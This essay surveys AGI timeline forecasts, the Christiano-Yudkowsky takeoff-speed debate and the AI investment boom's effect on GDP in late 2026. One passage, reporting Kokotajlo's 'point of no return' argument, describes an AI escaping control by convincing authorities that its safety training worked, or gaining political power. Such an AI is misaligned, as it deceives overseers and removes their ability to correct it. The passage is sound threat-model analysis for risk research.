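# The economy and society in the years before AGI: growth, disruption and what it means for "the world to get crazy"

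## What forecasts of the years before AGI describe

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do practically all the cognitive work humans can do. Several large companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are trying to build it. They start with large language models, which are programs that learn to predict the next word by training on enormous amounts of text. The companies then train these models further to answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks on a computer.

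Forecasts of AGI usually give a date, but people who agree on the date can disagree completely about the years before it. Some expect AI well short of AGI to transform the economy first, with output growing several times faster than usual and whole occupations disappearing. Others expect growth to look ordinary until very late, either because they think AGI will arrive before workplaces and legislatures have time to change, or because they think AI will spread slowly and AGI is decades away.

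### What counts as AGI

A forecast milestone is a condition that someone could later check, with a date or a probability attached. AGI is an awkward milestone because the term began as the name of a research programme and wasn't designed as a test. Mark Gubrud proposed an early definition in 1997. In 2001 Shane Legg, unaware of Gubrud's work, coined the term again for a book by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026).

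*AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (Musser, 2026) describes how people have since come to use "AGI" for machines that surpass humans, which the pioneers had called artificial superintelligence. But a system's breadth is separate from its level of ability. The first large language models, for example, were general but barely articulate, and a pocket calculator is superhuman only at arithmetic. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, therefore holds that AGI arrived years ago with language models. Joscha Bach, one of the pioneers, thinks a truly intelligent system would learn far more than current models do from far less reading.

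In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, the company's president, Greg Brockman, and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, both said that AGI was here. The AGI Society pointed out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither gave a definition or a test. As they use the term, the years before AGI are already over, but they didn't tie the claim to any particular ability, so nothing about growth or jobs follows from it.

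Definitions of AGI that name an ability differ because they serve different purposes. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines it as human-level performance across a battery of cognitive tasks and explicitly excludes economic value. For policy planning at the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) chose an economic definition in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, which covers systems that match or beat people at most economically valuable work in many different fields. A system could meet only one of these definitions, for example by passing every cognitive test but costing too much to employ, or by doing most paid work but failing a memory test.

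*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a standing panel of experts and skilled forecasters, gives the most exact definition of AGI in current use. A system counts as AGI if customers can buy it, it outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation on at least 90 percent of that occupation's useful non-physical tasks, and running it costs at most five times as much as the equivalent human labour. A system that cost four times as much as an accountant would still qualify, but few employers would have a reason to replace the accountant with it, so AGI by this definition could arrive without much effect on accountants' jobs.

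In a 2023 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues attribute this 69-year gap to deployment, which they take full automation to require in addition to capability. However, the questionnaire told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, in both cases. Since an occupation is a bundle of tasks, machines that can do every task by 2047 should also be able to do every occupation by then. Much of the gap is probably due to how the questions were worded, so medians from such surveys should be treated with caution.

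### Dates current at the end of 2026

Some of the earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive during 2027. This means, roughly, that an AI company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on automated ones than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that, before 2028, AI would be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and able to automate all white-collar work. This much broader milestone corresponds to AGI, whereas a superhuman AI researcher could in principle exist while law firms and schools still needed their staff. The forecast for 2027 assumes that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

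Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By mid-November he expected AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and thought 2027 plausible (Patel 2026, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*). The speed of progress in mathematics was a large part of why he changed his mind. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano judges AI by its power instead of its skill. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Christiano sees a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence strong enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year.

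Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a longer wait. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 27 November 2026) brought Erdil together with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. They disagreed mainly about an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. Erdil put the chance that such a loop yields AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at about 20 percent, and Kokotajlo put it at more than 50 percent. Erdil thinks full automation is as likely as not by 2040. This isn't directly comparable with Patel's 2030 date for expertise in every field, because full automation ordinarily includes physical work as well.

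The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, surveyed in April and May 2026, gave later dates still. The median was 2050 among its experts and 2047 among its superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting. Both dates assume that AGI comes before 2100, to which the median expert gave an 80 percent chance. The experts' answers therefore imply a roughly 40 percent chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80 percent), with even odds some years later.

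All these forecasts have changed, some of them quickly. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software, had moved from late 2029 to mid 2028 within three months. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that the group's dates moved only slightly earlier in August, when Kokotajlo gave even odds to a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. By November everyone in the group thought 2027 likely. The largest single cause was an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically. Erdil has also changed his forecast. In a 2025 interview with Patel, he still put AGI three decades away.

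Recent experience counts against the panel's late dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated it most, AI experts had underestimated it somewhat less, and the heads of AI companies had been a little too optimistic. This result is weaker evidence for 2027, because people who forecast 18 months of gradual improvement well could still misjudge the last stretch to expertise in every field. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thinks it is a clear mistake to rule out superintelligence in 2027. But in *Quickly, There’s No Time* (2026), he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher that year at somewhat under 50 percent and worries that others have begun to treat full superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline.

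### Capability, diffusion and economic effect

People who disagree about these dates often mix up three questions: how capable AI becomes, how widely it spreads, and how the economy and its institutions respond. Sarma and colleagues separate them because a laboratory demonstration, working deployment and the transformation of society may each happen on its own timeline. Mowshowitz similarly distinguishes three points in time: when a system with given abilities exists, when it has some impact in the physical world, and when human decisions can no longer change the course of events.

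Capability is what an AI system can do. Diffusion is the spread of AI through actual work, and its natural measure is the share of suitable work for which people use AI. A model that can draft any commercial contract as well as a good solicitor has that capability on the day of its release, but law firms may take years to rely on it because clients object, insurers hesitate or the firms' files are disorganised. Even once firms rely on it, the effect on the economy remains open. Contracts might become so cheap that businesses order five times as many, or businesses might order the same number and spend the savings on something else, while junior solicitors look for other work. A legislature might also require a human signature on every page.

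A forecast of AGI by 2030 and a forecast of ordinary economic growth in 2030 can therefore both be correct, because AI could reach that level of capability before it is used widely enough to change growth.

Capability and diffusion are hard to separate in practice, because low use of AI could reflect either limited models or slow organisations. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) discusses a reply to an earlier essay from a reader who uses AI at work every day and reported seeing nothing like the progress Patel had described. Patel attributes the gap to the models, which he says lack basic abilities to learn, rather than to slow offices. He argues that anyone who thinks a system like GPT-6 could already automate all white-collar work has a naive idea of what automating a job involves. The two explanations lead to very different expectations for the years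 just before AGI. If Patel is right, low use is partly due to missing capability and could jump once a laboratory develops it. If slow organisations are the main obstacle, a better model will not speed up adoption much.

### The economic measures

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of all the final goods and services a country produces in a year. Growth rates normally refer to real GDP, which is GDP adjusted for inflation.

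Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per unit of labour and capital combined. A firm that makes more with the same staff and machines has raised its TFP. Building data centres raises a country's GDP straight away, because construction counts as output, whether or not TFP later rises.

The labour share is the fraction of national income that goes to workers, and the rest goes to the owners of capital. If the labour share fell, GDP could rise steeply while most households noticed little benefit.

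Labour force participation is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. People who lose a job and stop looking for another leave the labour force and no longer count as unemployed, so participation can fall without a rise in the unemployment rate.

### The arithmetic of growth

Growth compounds, so each year's percentage increase applies to output that already includes all the earlier increases. At a growth rate *g*, written as a decimal, output after *t* years is (1 + *g*)^*t* times its starting level, and it doubles every ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years. Dividing 70 by the percentage rate gives nearly the same doubling time at low rates.

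| Growth per year | Doubling time | Level after 15 years (start = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 135 |
| 4.7% | 15.1 years | 199 |
| 10% | 7.3 years | 418 |
| 15% | 5.0 years | 814 |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 5,119 |

The 2 percent row is the historical baseline for the United States, where output per person has grown by about that much a year, on average, since the late nineteenth century, through electrification, the car and the computer. Total US GDP has grown at roughly the same rate since 2000. At 4.7 percent, an economy doubles in 15 years instead of 35. People would notice the difference but still recognise the economy. When forecasters apply the term "explosive growth" to world output, they usually mean growth of at least 30 percent a year. Fifteen years at that rate would multiply output about fifty times.

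The later AGI arrives, the more time there is for any of this to happen first. If a transformed economy means at least one whose output has doubled since the end of 2026, output would have to grow by 19 percent a year to get there by the end of 2030, Patel's date. The required rate falls to 5.1 percent for the end of 2040, Erdil's median for full automation, and to 2.9 percent for the end of 2050. Anyone who expects AGI in 2030 and a transformed economy before it is therefore forecasting growth at more than nine times the normal American rate, starting almost at once. If AGI arrives in 2050, growth would have to be only about one and a half times the normal rate.

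## What it means to say that the world gets crazy before AGI

"Takeoff" usually means the period in which AI goes from a small influence on the world to an overwhelming one. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) thought people mainly disagreed about the years before anyone builds a superintelligent AI, not about what such an AI would do afterwards. He expected very powerful AI to arrive in a world where "crazy stuff is already happening", because weaker AI would have transformed the economy first. People have since argued about whether he is right and what would count as crazy.

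### Why weaker AI might transform the economy first

Christiano's argument has two premises. The first is that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so someone will build a slightly worse AGI before anyone builds AGI. The second is that this slightly worse version would be enormously valuable and would affect growth and military power almost as much as AGI.

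Christiano argues that if investors can see the profits coming, they will fund each useful step in AI as soon as it is possible, so the economic value of AI will climb gradually. Suppose a company could raise enough money to train an AI capable of taking over the world. Six months earlier, someone could have profitably raised half as much to train an AI that merely transformed the world, because they would have had six months of huge profits before the better system appeared. The same reasoning applies to the six months before that. He makes a similar argument about deployment. People take years to put current AI to use and might put extremely powerful AI to use almost at once, so at some point between the two there will be AI that takes an intermediate time to deploy.

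Christiano turned the prediction into a test that needs only world output statistics. He predicts that output will double over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles, and over a complete eight-year period before the first two-year period in which it doubles. He calls a path that passes the four-year test a slow takeoff. World output now doubles about every 25 years, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander's summary of the dispute on his blog Astral Codex Ten. That is growth of 2.8 percent a year. Doubling in eight years takes growth of about 9 percent a year, in four years about 19 percent, in two years about 41 percent and in one year 100 percent.

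"Slow" is a confusing name for four years of growth at several times the normal rate. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had used "slow takeoff" for a transition lasting decades or centuries, and would have called Christiano's version moderate. In a slow takeoff in Christiano's sense, AI also changes the world earlier relative to the arrival of superintelligence, though not necessarily earlier on the calendar, since people who expect a slow takeoff often expect superintelligence later as well.

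Alexander explains why people who worry about AI care whether takeoff is slow or fast. In a slow takeoff, governments can see that something enormous is happening, researchers can test systems slightly below human level, and the outcome depends on the usual muddled interaction of many companies and states. In a fast takeoff, very powerful AI arrives with little warning, before weaker AI has changed the economy much. Researchers have to prepare their safety methods without slightly weaker systems to test them on, and whoever builds the powerful system first has most of the control.

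### Historical precedents for a sudden doubling

Christiano's test limits how abruptly growth can accelerate. Before output doubles in some number of years, it should already have doubled over a period at most four times as long. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* uses estimates of world output going back to prehistory to check whether growth has ever broken this rule.

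They found two apparent exceptions. Output doubled in the thousand years between 4000 and 3000 BC, although it had never before doubled in as few as 4,000 years. It also doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, with no record of an earlier doubling that took 24,000 years or less. At the growth rate just before that period, doubling would have taken about 45,000 years. The doubling in the three centuries after 1300 is nearly a third exception, but output had fallen during the two centuries before, so part of that doubling was probably a recovery.

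Estimates of output for dates as early as 4000 BC are largely guesses about population combined with an assumption that income per person hardly changed, so better data could remove both exceptions to the rule. If the exceptions are real, they weaken Christiano's case, because both fall around the beginnings of farming, and many people who expect a fast takeoff think AGI will be a change of at least that size. Nothing in the last 5,000 years breaks the rule, including the Industrial Revolution.

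### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that superintelligent AI will probably kill everyone, went through Christiano's essay line by line in September 2021, and the two then debated it in a chat channel. In the transcript (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), Yudkowsky mainly expects growth to continue at about 5 percent a year, with no period of explosive growth, until "everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds" without warning.

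One of his reasons is regulation. He pointed out that researchers could already design a vaccine in a day, and that the rest of the time was spent getting permission to sell it. An AI that designed vaccines in an hour would therefore add almost nothing to output. He thought the same of houses, aircraft and medical technology. He also imagined that the company whose AI ends the world could use the same technology to make a true self-driving car, but that regulators would normally not have approved the car until a few years after the world ended. He expected world GDP to stay near its trend until some AI was powerful enough to bypass the bureaucracy.

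Christiano answered that AI could help people make more factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors, mining equipment and power lines. Some countries might refuse to build them, but he thought it unlikely that every country would. Yudkowsky replied that the whole developed world rejects open borders, even though nobody coordinated this. That reply seems weaker than his point about vaccines, because open borders have organised opponents almost everywhere, while a country that wants more solar panels can usually find somewhere to put a factory. Even so, an economy in which AI speeds up manufacturing but not housing or medicine would have trouble growing by 19 percent a year.

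Yudkowsky also rejected the premise that a slightly worse AGI would have nearly the same impact. Chimpanzees have most of the biological machinery of human brains but less than a tenth of humanity's effect on the world. Nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with 95 percent of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. In a nuclear pile, the reaction dies away if each neutron leads to an average of 0.999 new neutrons and keeps growing if it leads to 1.001, so a tiny improvement in design makes a vast difference in output. Alexander makes the same point with an imaginary AI whose IQ triples every year. Its progress is equally fast throughout, but the year it goes from 5 to 15 produces a paper in a minor journal, and the year it goes from 66 to 200 changes everything in society.

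Christiano and Yudkowsky spent longest on the chimpanzee analogy. Christiano argues that evolution never selected chimpanzees for science or technology, so a small change could unlock a large unused ability. AI companies do select for usefulness, and if a simple change made their product ten times better, they would make it straight away. Yudkowsky replied that evolution hadn't selected humans for nuclear engineering either, yet brains that evolved for chipping handaxes and outwitting other humans were general enough to do it. He concluded that some designs must generalise very widely, and he saw no reason why developers should first find a half-general one and then have years to spread it through the economy. Alexander concluded that the analogy is weak evidence, which seems right. Christiano's explanation shows why the jump from chimpanzees to humans might not repeat itself, but it doesn't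 establish that AI will improve smoothly.

They disagreed in a similar way about prototypes. Yudkowsky thought breakthroughs often come from a small group outside the mainstream of a large field, as with the Wright brothers. He also cited DeepMind's AlphaGo, which played Go far better than earlier programs. Christiano thought leaps like AlphaGo's happen when a large laboratory enters a field where individual programmers had set the standard. He expected that by the time anyone builds AGI, a newcomer would be competing with an industry that had invested trillions of dollars. He conceded that his view would move towards Yudkowsky's if total research spending went from $100 billion in all of history to $1 trillion in a single year.

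They also looked for a bet. Christiano proposed that world output would grow by 10 percent in some year "before doom". Yudkowsky said this was compatible with his model, but he would take it as a sign that Christiano was right, provided AI was clearly the cause and the year wasn't a rebound from a pandemic. They could find no equivalent bet that would favour Yudkowsky before the end of the world. Years of ordinary growth are therefore poor evidence for either man. Yudkowsky expects them, and Christiano can say that the faster growth is still to come, at least until AI is so powerful that there is no time left for a four-year doubling.

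### What happens if AI output triples every year

Some years later Christiano had become less confident of his own test. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* argues that even if AI improves gradually, its contribution could remain too small to show up in GDP until it is close to transforming everything. In a reply to the post, Christiano raises his probability of a fast takeoff from 30 percent to between 40 and 50 percent. The reply can be identified as his because the writer recalls giving the 30 percent estimate in the original takeoff essay. (Alexander reported Christiano's estimate as about one in three.)

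His calculation starts from a deliberately simple case in which AI is a perfect substitute for people, so that total output is human output plus AI output. Suppose that human output stays at 100 and AI output triples every year. Total output first doubles within a year when AI goes from 100 to 300, which takes the total from 200 to 400. The four years before that look like this:

| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth over the year |
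|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 101.2 | – |
| 1 | 3.7 | 103.7 | 2.4% |
| 2 | 11.1 | 111.1 | 7.1% |
| 3 | 33.3 | 133.3 | 20% |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 5 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

The total rises from 101.2 in year 0 to 200 in year 4, just short of doubling. A little ordinary growth in human output completes the doubling, so threefold growth is almost exactly the boundary between slow and fast takeoff.

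In general, if AI output multiplies by *r* each year, total output can double within a year once AI output reaches 1/(*r* − 2) times human output. At *r* = 4, that threshold is half of human output. Total output has grown by about 50 percent in the four years before AI reaches it, so the takeoff is fast. At *r* = 2.5, the threshold is twice human output, and total output has nearly tripled in the preceding four years, so the takeoff is slow.

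Christiano thought that AI output was growing faster than threefold when he wrote, which on this model alone would mean a fast takeoff, but he expected several things to slow that growth. People and AI are partly complements, meaning that they produce more together than they would separately, as when an AI drafts a contract and a solicitor catches its mistakes. Factories and computers also take time to build, and investment can't keep multiplying once it has reached hundreds of billions of dollars. But companies might put a large share of their AI to work on AI research, which would accelerate progress while AI's total output is still small. Tom Davidson has built a model of this feedback. Christiano put almost all of his probability for fast takeoff on paths close to the boundary, and gave less than 10 percent to the abrupt kind of jump that Yudkowsky expects.

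Even a path that only just counts as slow would look ordinary for a long time. In the table, AI adds 2.4 percent to output in the first of the four years, no more than a strong recovery from a recession could add. Everyone would notice the growth only in the last two years. Someone who waits for output to double before concluding that a slow takeoff is under way will reach that conclusion just as the one-year doubling begins.

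Christiano thought the biggest open question was how much revenue AGI-like systems would earn before they became transformative. He considered a slow takeoff very likely if that revenue reached tens of trillions of dollars. If it reached only tens or hundreds of billions, he thought the speed of takeoff would depend heavily on how investors valued the companies. According to *the tables have turned on ai sceptics* (2026), OpenAI's revenue roughly tripled or quadrupled in 2025 and Anthropic's grew about ninefold. Anthropic's revenue then tripled in a single quarter, and by early May 2026 it was approaching a rate of $45 billion a year. The post warns against projecting that pace forward.

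Revenue gives only a rough idea of AI output, and so of where the world stands in the table, because customers may gain much more from AI than they pay for it, and some of what they pay is money they used to spend on other software. Suppose that Anthropic's $45 billion were the whole of AI output, and that everything else the world produces were worth a constant $100 trillion. With threefold growth, AI output would reach the 1.2 percent of year 0 in 2029 and equal human output in 2033. At the end of 2030, when Patel expects AI to match the best human experts in every field, AI output would be about 7 percent of human output and would be adding less than 5 percent a year to growth. Counting the other AI companies brings these dates forward by perhaps a year. Faster growth would also bring them forward, but it would push the path further into fast takeoff. It is therefore hard to believe both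 that AGI will arrive by 2030 and that the economy will double before it does.

### Losing control before growth moves

Daniel Kokotajlo thinks the focus on output is a mistake. In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, he argues that what matters is the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. This could be the day a company deploys a dangerous system, but he thinks it might come much earlier and would probably be a gradual loss of influence.

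More capable AI would cause both faster growth and a point of no return, but the two might require different capabilities and would follow after different delays. To speed up the whole world economy, companies must design and test new products, build factories and compete with established firms, using AI that is cheaper than the workers it replaces. One very capable system might be enough to gain political power, even if it cost a million dollars a day to run. An AI trying to escape control might only need to help convince the authorities that its safety training had worked and that the critics were paranoid, which many respected people would probably be saying already. Kokotajlo also considers that AI could make public debate so much worse that societies can no longer deal with the problem, and that rival powers could keep their best AI for themselves rather than sell it.

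Kokotajlo's historical example is European colonialism. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and controlled the oceans. World output was still on roughly the trend it had followed since antiquity, and its growth didn't pick up much until about 1850. For the people they conquered, the world had changed beyond recognition long before the change was visible in world output. Kokotajlo warns against relying heavily on the analogy, and Europeans did already have human abilities and human allies. The example shows that one group can lose control of its future while world output looks normal, but not how likely that is with AI.

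Kokotajlo also describes a case in which Christiano's test gives the wrong answer in the other direction. A government requisitions the country's large computing centres and builds a human-level AGI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The AGI soon outmanoeuvres its opponents, but it is too expensive to transform the economy, and output doubles over four years before it doubles in one. The test would classify this as a slow takeoff, although AGI had arrived in an ordinary world. This is a defect for anyone interested in the years before AGI, because the test compares only two periods of growth, and the four-year doubling could take place entirely after AGI exists.

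Kokotajlo proposes five questions to use instead of GDP when describing the period before a possible point of no return. Are there smaller failures to learn from? Are the AI systems diverse, or all copies of one model? Are people widely alarmed about the risk? Do many projects share the lead? And is the world "weird and crazy", with important things happening fast and new technologies upsetting everyone's plans? GDP is a poor measure of control, and these questions come closer to what worries him, but they are much harder to check. People who disagree about everything else can still look up GDP, but they can argue for years about whether a point of no return has passed, and by definition it would be too late to do much about it once they agreed.

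### Which kinds of crazy the world has reached

"Crazy" growth usually means 30 percent a year. The researcher Ajeya Cotra, in a definition Kokotajlo quotes, describes transformative AI as software that would make the world economy's growth rate ten times faster, which would raise it from about 3 percent to about 30 percent. But Cotra assumes that people use the software everywhere it would be profitable. A system could therefore meet the definition while actual growth remained normal, because laws or habits kept it out of most workplaces. In late 2026, growth is far below 30 percent. It is also below the 10 percent in Christiano's proposed bet and the 9 percent needed for the economy to double in eight years. Some economists expect bottlenecks to keep growth low even as AI improves.

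In the 2021 debate Christiano also defined "things get crazy" in terms of investment: Google spending hundreds of billions of dollars on automating AI research, a massive expansion of chip manufacturing, and speculative valuations that would draw a significant fraction of world output into AI. Yudkowsky objected that Tesla and Bitcoin had also soared without much effect on housing or steel. Late 2026 fits part of Christiano's description. The largest technology companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres and chips, and investors value AI companies very highly. However, much of that computing power serves customers instead of automating research. Christiano also thought that AI revenues would probably be in the trillions by then, while Anthropic's are in the tens of billions.

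"Crazy" can also mean that events move faster than institutions can respond. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sees the present this way. In *Import AI 458*, published in May, Clark (2026) described companies in several countries building powerful technology "at breakneck speed", with no coordinated slowdown and with commercial and geopolitical rivalry diverting attention from the risks to the species. He was already asking how to live through "the singularity", a term for runaway technological change. Clark works at the centre of the industry, where things move fastest, but the forecasts give some support to his description. Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder moved forward by more than a year within three months, and few legislatures can write a law in that time. Late 2026 is probably crazy in this sense for AI research and the people who try to govern it, but most other institutions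 have yet to face anything comparable.

A loss of human influence is harder to judge. Companies and governments still decide which systems to train and release, and there is no good evidence that an AI has taken over those decisions. Even Christiano's warning about an AI able to overthrow the government concerns the coming year. But the losses Kokotajlo has in mind could begin when people wrongly believe that a safety method works, and nobody would notice them at the time.

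The remaining meaning of "crazy" is public alarm, of which there is plenty in late 2026. Christiano expected it to accompany rapid growth, but it has arrived while growth is still ordinary. Yudkowsky warned that alarmed people don't necessarily do what the situation calls for. He pointed out that the whole world was frightened during the Covid pandemic, yet regulators carried on at their usual pace, and rich countries didn't rush to build more vaccine factories once they had most of the doses they needed.

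## The investment boom

AI has so far affected the economy mainly through the money companies spend on building it. Companies have to build data centres and fill them with computers, which then have to run for some time before they save a bank or a hospital much work. In *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), economists at the US Federal Reserve, describe this sequence as typical of general-purpose technologies, which are inventions like electricity that eventually change most industries. The technology gets better and cheaper, firms invest in it, and productivity rises measurably only years later. The economists concluded in July that the evidence fitted a "buildout phase". Investment was booming, but any effects on jobs and productivity had not spread beyond a few exposed industries.

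Faster growth in the years before AGI could therefore come from building AI rather than from using it. This growth requires only that investors expect AI to be profitable, and it can stop if they change their minds.

### What companies spend and earn

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta made about $410 billion of capital investments in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). By October 2026, they planned to invest up to $740 billion that year. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026) gives about $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft and up to $145 billion for Meta. Some of this spending has little to do with AI. Amazon also builds warehouses, and servers and networking equipment made up only about a third of its property and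 equipment at the end of 2025, according to Soto and colleagues. But capital spending also leaves out the data centres that the companies lease, and they are leasing more and more of them. Goldman Sachs projected more than $1 trillion of AI investment worldwide in 2026, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Does the Economy Have Too Much Riding on AI?* (2026).

Much of the money goes to Nvidia. In the quarter it reported in November, its revenue was $115.8 billion, twice that of a year earlier, and its profit was $65.3 billion, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). About 93 percent of the revenue came from data centres.

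The companies that sell AI models earn far less than Nvidia. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had combined annualized revenue of $30.5 billion in December 2025, which is that month's revenue multiplied by twelve. Ajeya Cotra had forecast $17 billion, although part of the error probably came from a starting figure that was too low. Her median forecast for December 2026 was $110 billion. Even if she is right, the three companies will be earning less in a year than Nvidia does in a quarter.

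On 19 November Anthropic sold 980 million shares to the public at $83 each, an offering of about $81 billion and the largest on record. The shares rose 17 percent that day, bringing the company's value to roughly $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). That is nearly forty times the annualized revenue Anthropic was approaching in May, though its revenue has presumably grown since. Within a week the shares had fallen below $83, Thomas Terrats reported in Fortune's *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* (2026). By 4 December they were about 45 percent above the offering price, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026).

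### How the spending enters GDP

Statisticians calculate GDP by adding up spending and correcting for trade:

GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

When an American company buys a $1 million server from Taiwan, investment and imports both rise by $1 million, and US GDP stays the same because the server was made abroad. Imported parts make up roughly 75 percent of the cost of a data centre, according to TechRadar's *'Basically zero'*. At that share, a $10 billion data centre directly adds only about $2.5 billion to US output.

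Growth also depends on how much spending rises from year to year, not on its level. The increase from $410 billion to $740 billion is about 1 percent of a US economy of roughly $33 trillion. If all of it went into American data centres and three-quarters paid for imports, it would add about a quarter of a percentage point to growth. If the companies spent $740 billion again in 2027, their spending would add nothing to that year's growth.

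Estimates of how much the investment boom contributed to US growth in 2025 differ widely, largely because of how they treat imports. Jason Furman of Harvard calculated that investment in technology and software accounted for 92 percent of growth in the first half of the year, without subtracting imports. Jan Hatzius, the chief economist of Goldman Sachs, does subtract them, and called the contribution for the year "basically zero", according to TechRadar. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) also finds a much smaller effect on output than on demand. Investment in computers grew at annual rates of 104, 62 and 46 percent in the first three quarters of 2025, but foreign factories supplied much of the hardware.

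The Federal Reserve economists' estimates of AI's contribution to growth vary widely from one quarter to the next. In the last quarter of 2025, AI-related spending added 0.75 percentage points to the annual growth rate and imports took away 0.61, leaving 0.14, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026). In the first quarter of 2026, the contribution after subtracting imports was 0.73 points, out of growth of 2.1 percent. For the year to the second quarter, *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?* (Knightley, 2026) attributes 44 percent of growth to computers, software and data centres before subtracting imports and 36 percent afterwards. Knightley settles on about a third, because some of that spending has nothing to do with AI. Such percentages can mislead when growth is very low. The economy grew at an annual rate of only 0.2 percent in late 2025, so even 0.14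 points was most of its growth.

The latest official estimate, BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), puts growth at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter, up from 2.2 percent in the second quarter and revised from a first estimate of 3.4 percent. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) attributes the revision to the AI buildout, other software investment and consumer spending. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reported that, even in the first estimate, investment in computers grew at a rate of 37.4 percent and business investment as a whole at 12.7 percent, the fastest since 2020. If AI still accounted for a third of growth, it would have contributed about 1.4 points, though the true figure could be lower because imports also grew faster than in the second quarter. But growth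 over the four quarters to September averaged about 2.2 percent, close to the US rate since 2000.

None of these estimates shows what growth would have been without AI. Home building fell at a rate of 3.3 percent in the third quarter, partly because data centres competed with it for resources, and Knightley thinks technology spending displaced other business investment too. Without the boom, some of that building would have gone ahead. On the other hand, rising share prices have made households richer and more willing to spend. Knightley estimates this effect at 0.44 percent of GDP, but he assumes AI caused the entire $33 trillion rise in households' financial assets since late 2022, which is surely too much.

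Christiano's test uses world output, in which imports and exports cancel out, so a chip counts wherever it is made. But AI investment of $1 trillion is only about 1 percent of world output. Even if that investment doubled in a year, it would directly add only about one percentage point to world growth, and output must grow 9 percent a year to double in eight years. Growth that fast would have to come mainly from what the data centres produce.

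### What it would take to repay a year's spending

Suppose the four companies spend $740 billion in 2026, all of it on AI, and want a 10 percent annual return. If the equipment lasts *T* years, and a fraction *m* of each dollar of revenue remains after paying for electricity, staff and other running costs, the revenue they need in each of those years is

*R* = (740 / *m*) × 0.1 / (1 − 1.1^(−*T*)) billion dollars.

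| Equipment lasts | Revenue needed per year if *m* = 50% | If *m* = 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $595 billion | $992 billion |
| 5 years | $390 billion | $651 billion |
| 8 years | $277 billion | $462 billion |

The lifetime of the chips matters as much as the margin, because a working chip may be worth little once a much better one is on sale. Buildings and power connections last far longer than five years, so the middle row is somewhat pessimistic for them.

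That revenue repays only one year's spending. If the companies spend $740 billion every year, after five years they will need to earn a return on five years' worth of equipment, which would take about $2 trillion of revenue a year at a 50 percent margin. According to the Chinese journalist 董 in *AI崩盘终极推演*, Dario Perkins of the research firm TS Lombard cites a similar requirement of $2.5 trillion to $3 trillion by 2030, about 14 times the industry's current revenue.

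Two trillion dollars is a little under 2 percent of world output. If customers kept half the benefit and paid the other half to AI companies, AI would have to raise world output by almost 4 percent, about as much as the world economy normally grows in a year and a half. So the investment could pay off without AGI or anything like explosive growth, provided the gains arrive before the chips are obsolete.

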